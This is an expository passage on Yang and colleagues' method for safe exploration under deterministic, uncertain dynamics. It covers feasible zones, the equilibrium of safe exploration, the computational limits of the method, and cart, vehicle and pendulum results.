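Yang and colleagues ask how far safe exploration can get when the dynamics have no noise. Their uncertain model gives each state-action pair a set of possible next states that includes the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state is also in the zone, paired with at least one action. The zone's states therefore form a control invariant set under the worst case the model allows, and the pairs specify which actions are permitted in each state.

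Their method, safe equilibrium exploration, alternates between two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model. To do so, it repeatedly applies

 G(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s))·γ·max_{s′} min_{a′} G(s′, a′),

 where c(s) is 1 if s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and s′ ranges over the possible next states. The result is γ^N if a violation can occur after N steps despite the best control, and 0 if it can never occur. For the cart at position 15 and speed 5 with full braking, it is γ² when the dynamics are known.
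2. It tries every pair in the zone and records the true next state. For pairs outside the zone, it discards every next state that no function with the assumed slope bound L could produce, given what it now knows.

The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. When both stop changing, the method has reached what Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The zone is then the largest possible under the model, and the model is the best that can be learned from data in the zone.

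This is the dynamic counterpart of a stuck safe set. The parallel shows that an equilibrium need not be unique, although the paper refers to "the" equilibrium. The largest feasible zone under the true dynamics and the model that exact data from that zone would give always form an equilibrium. Starting from limited knowledge, the method reaches the smallest equilibrium, just as repeated certification from A0 leads to the smallest fixed point. If exploration stops short of the true largest zone, there are at least two equilibria.

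The program that Yang and colleagues ran does not always reach an equilibrium. Finding every next state that can be discarded is as hard as finding large groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other, a problem with no known fast algorithm. The program instead compares state-action pairs two at a time and discards a next state only if it conflicts with everything still possible at some other pair. It never discards the true next state as long as L is large enough, so exploration remains safe, but the zone may stop growing too early. The method also requires being able to start the system in any state, and it must go through every state and action one by one, which limits it to small problems.

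On the cart, the program initially knew the exact dynamics only near rest. The true slope bound is about 1.73.

| Assumed slope bound L | Iterations | Share of the true largest zone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Raising L from 1.90 to 2.00 makes the assumption only slightly more cautious but eliminates almost the whole zone. The whole-number grid may explain why, since a known pair one step away leaves nine possible next states for any L from 1.42 to just under 2, but thirteen for L = 2. The experiment may also differ slightly from the printed equations. Yang and colleagues mention a feasible action at position 20 and speed −15, but by their equations a cart starting there leaves the track at the fourth step, even with full braking.

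In a simulation of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle, the program reached 96% of the true largest zone. With a pendulum, it reached 52% when L was 3 but only 9% when L was 4. No violations occurred in any of the three systems, as the theory predicts, because the initial model contained the true dynamics by construction. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether no safe learner with the same knowledge could reach the pendulum's remaining 48%, or whether their pairwise comparison stopped too early.
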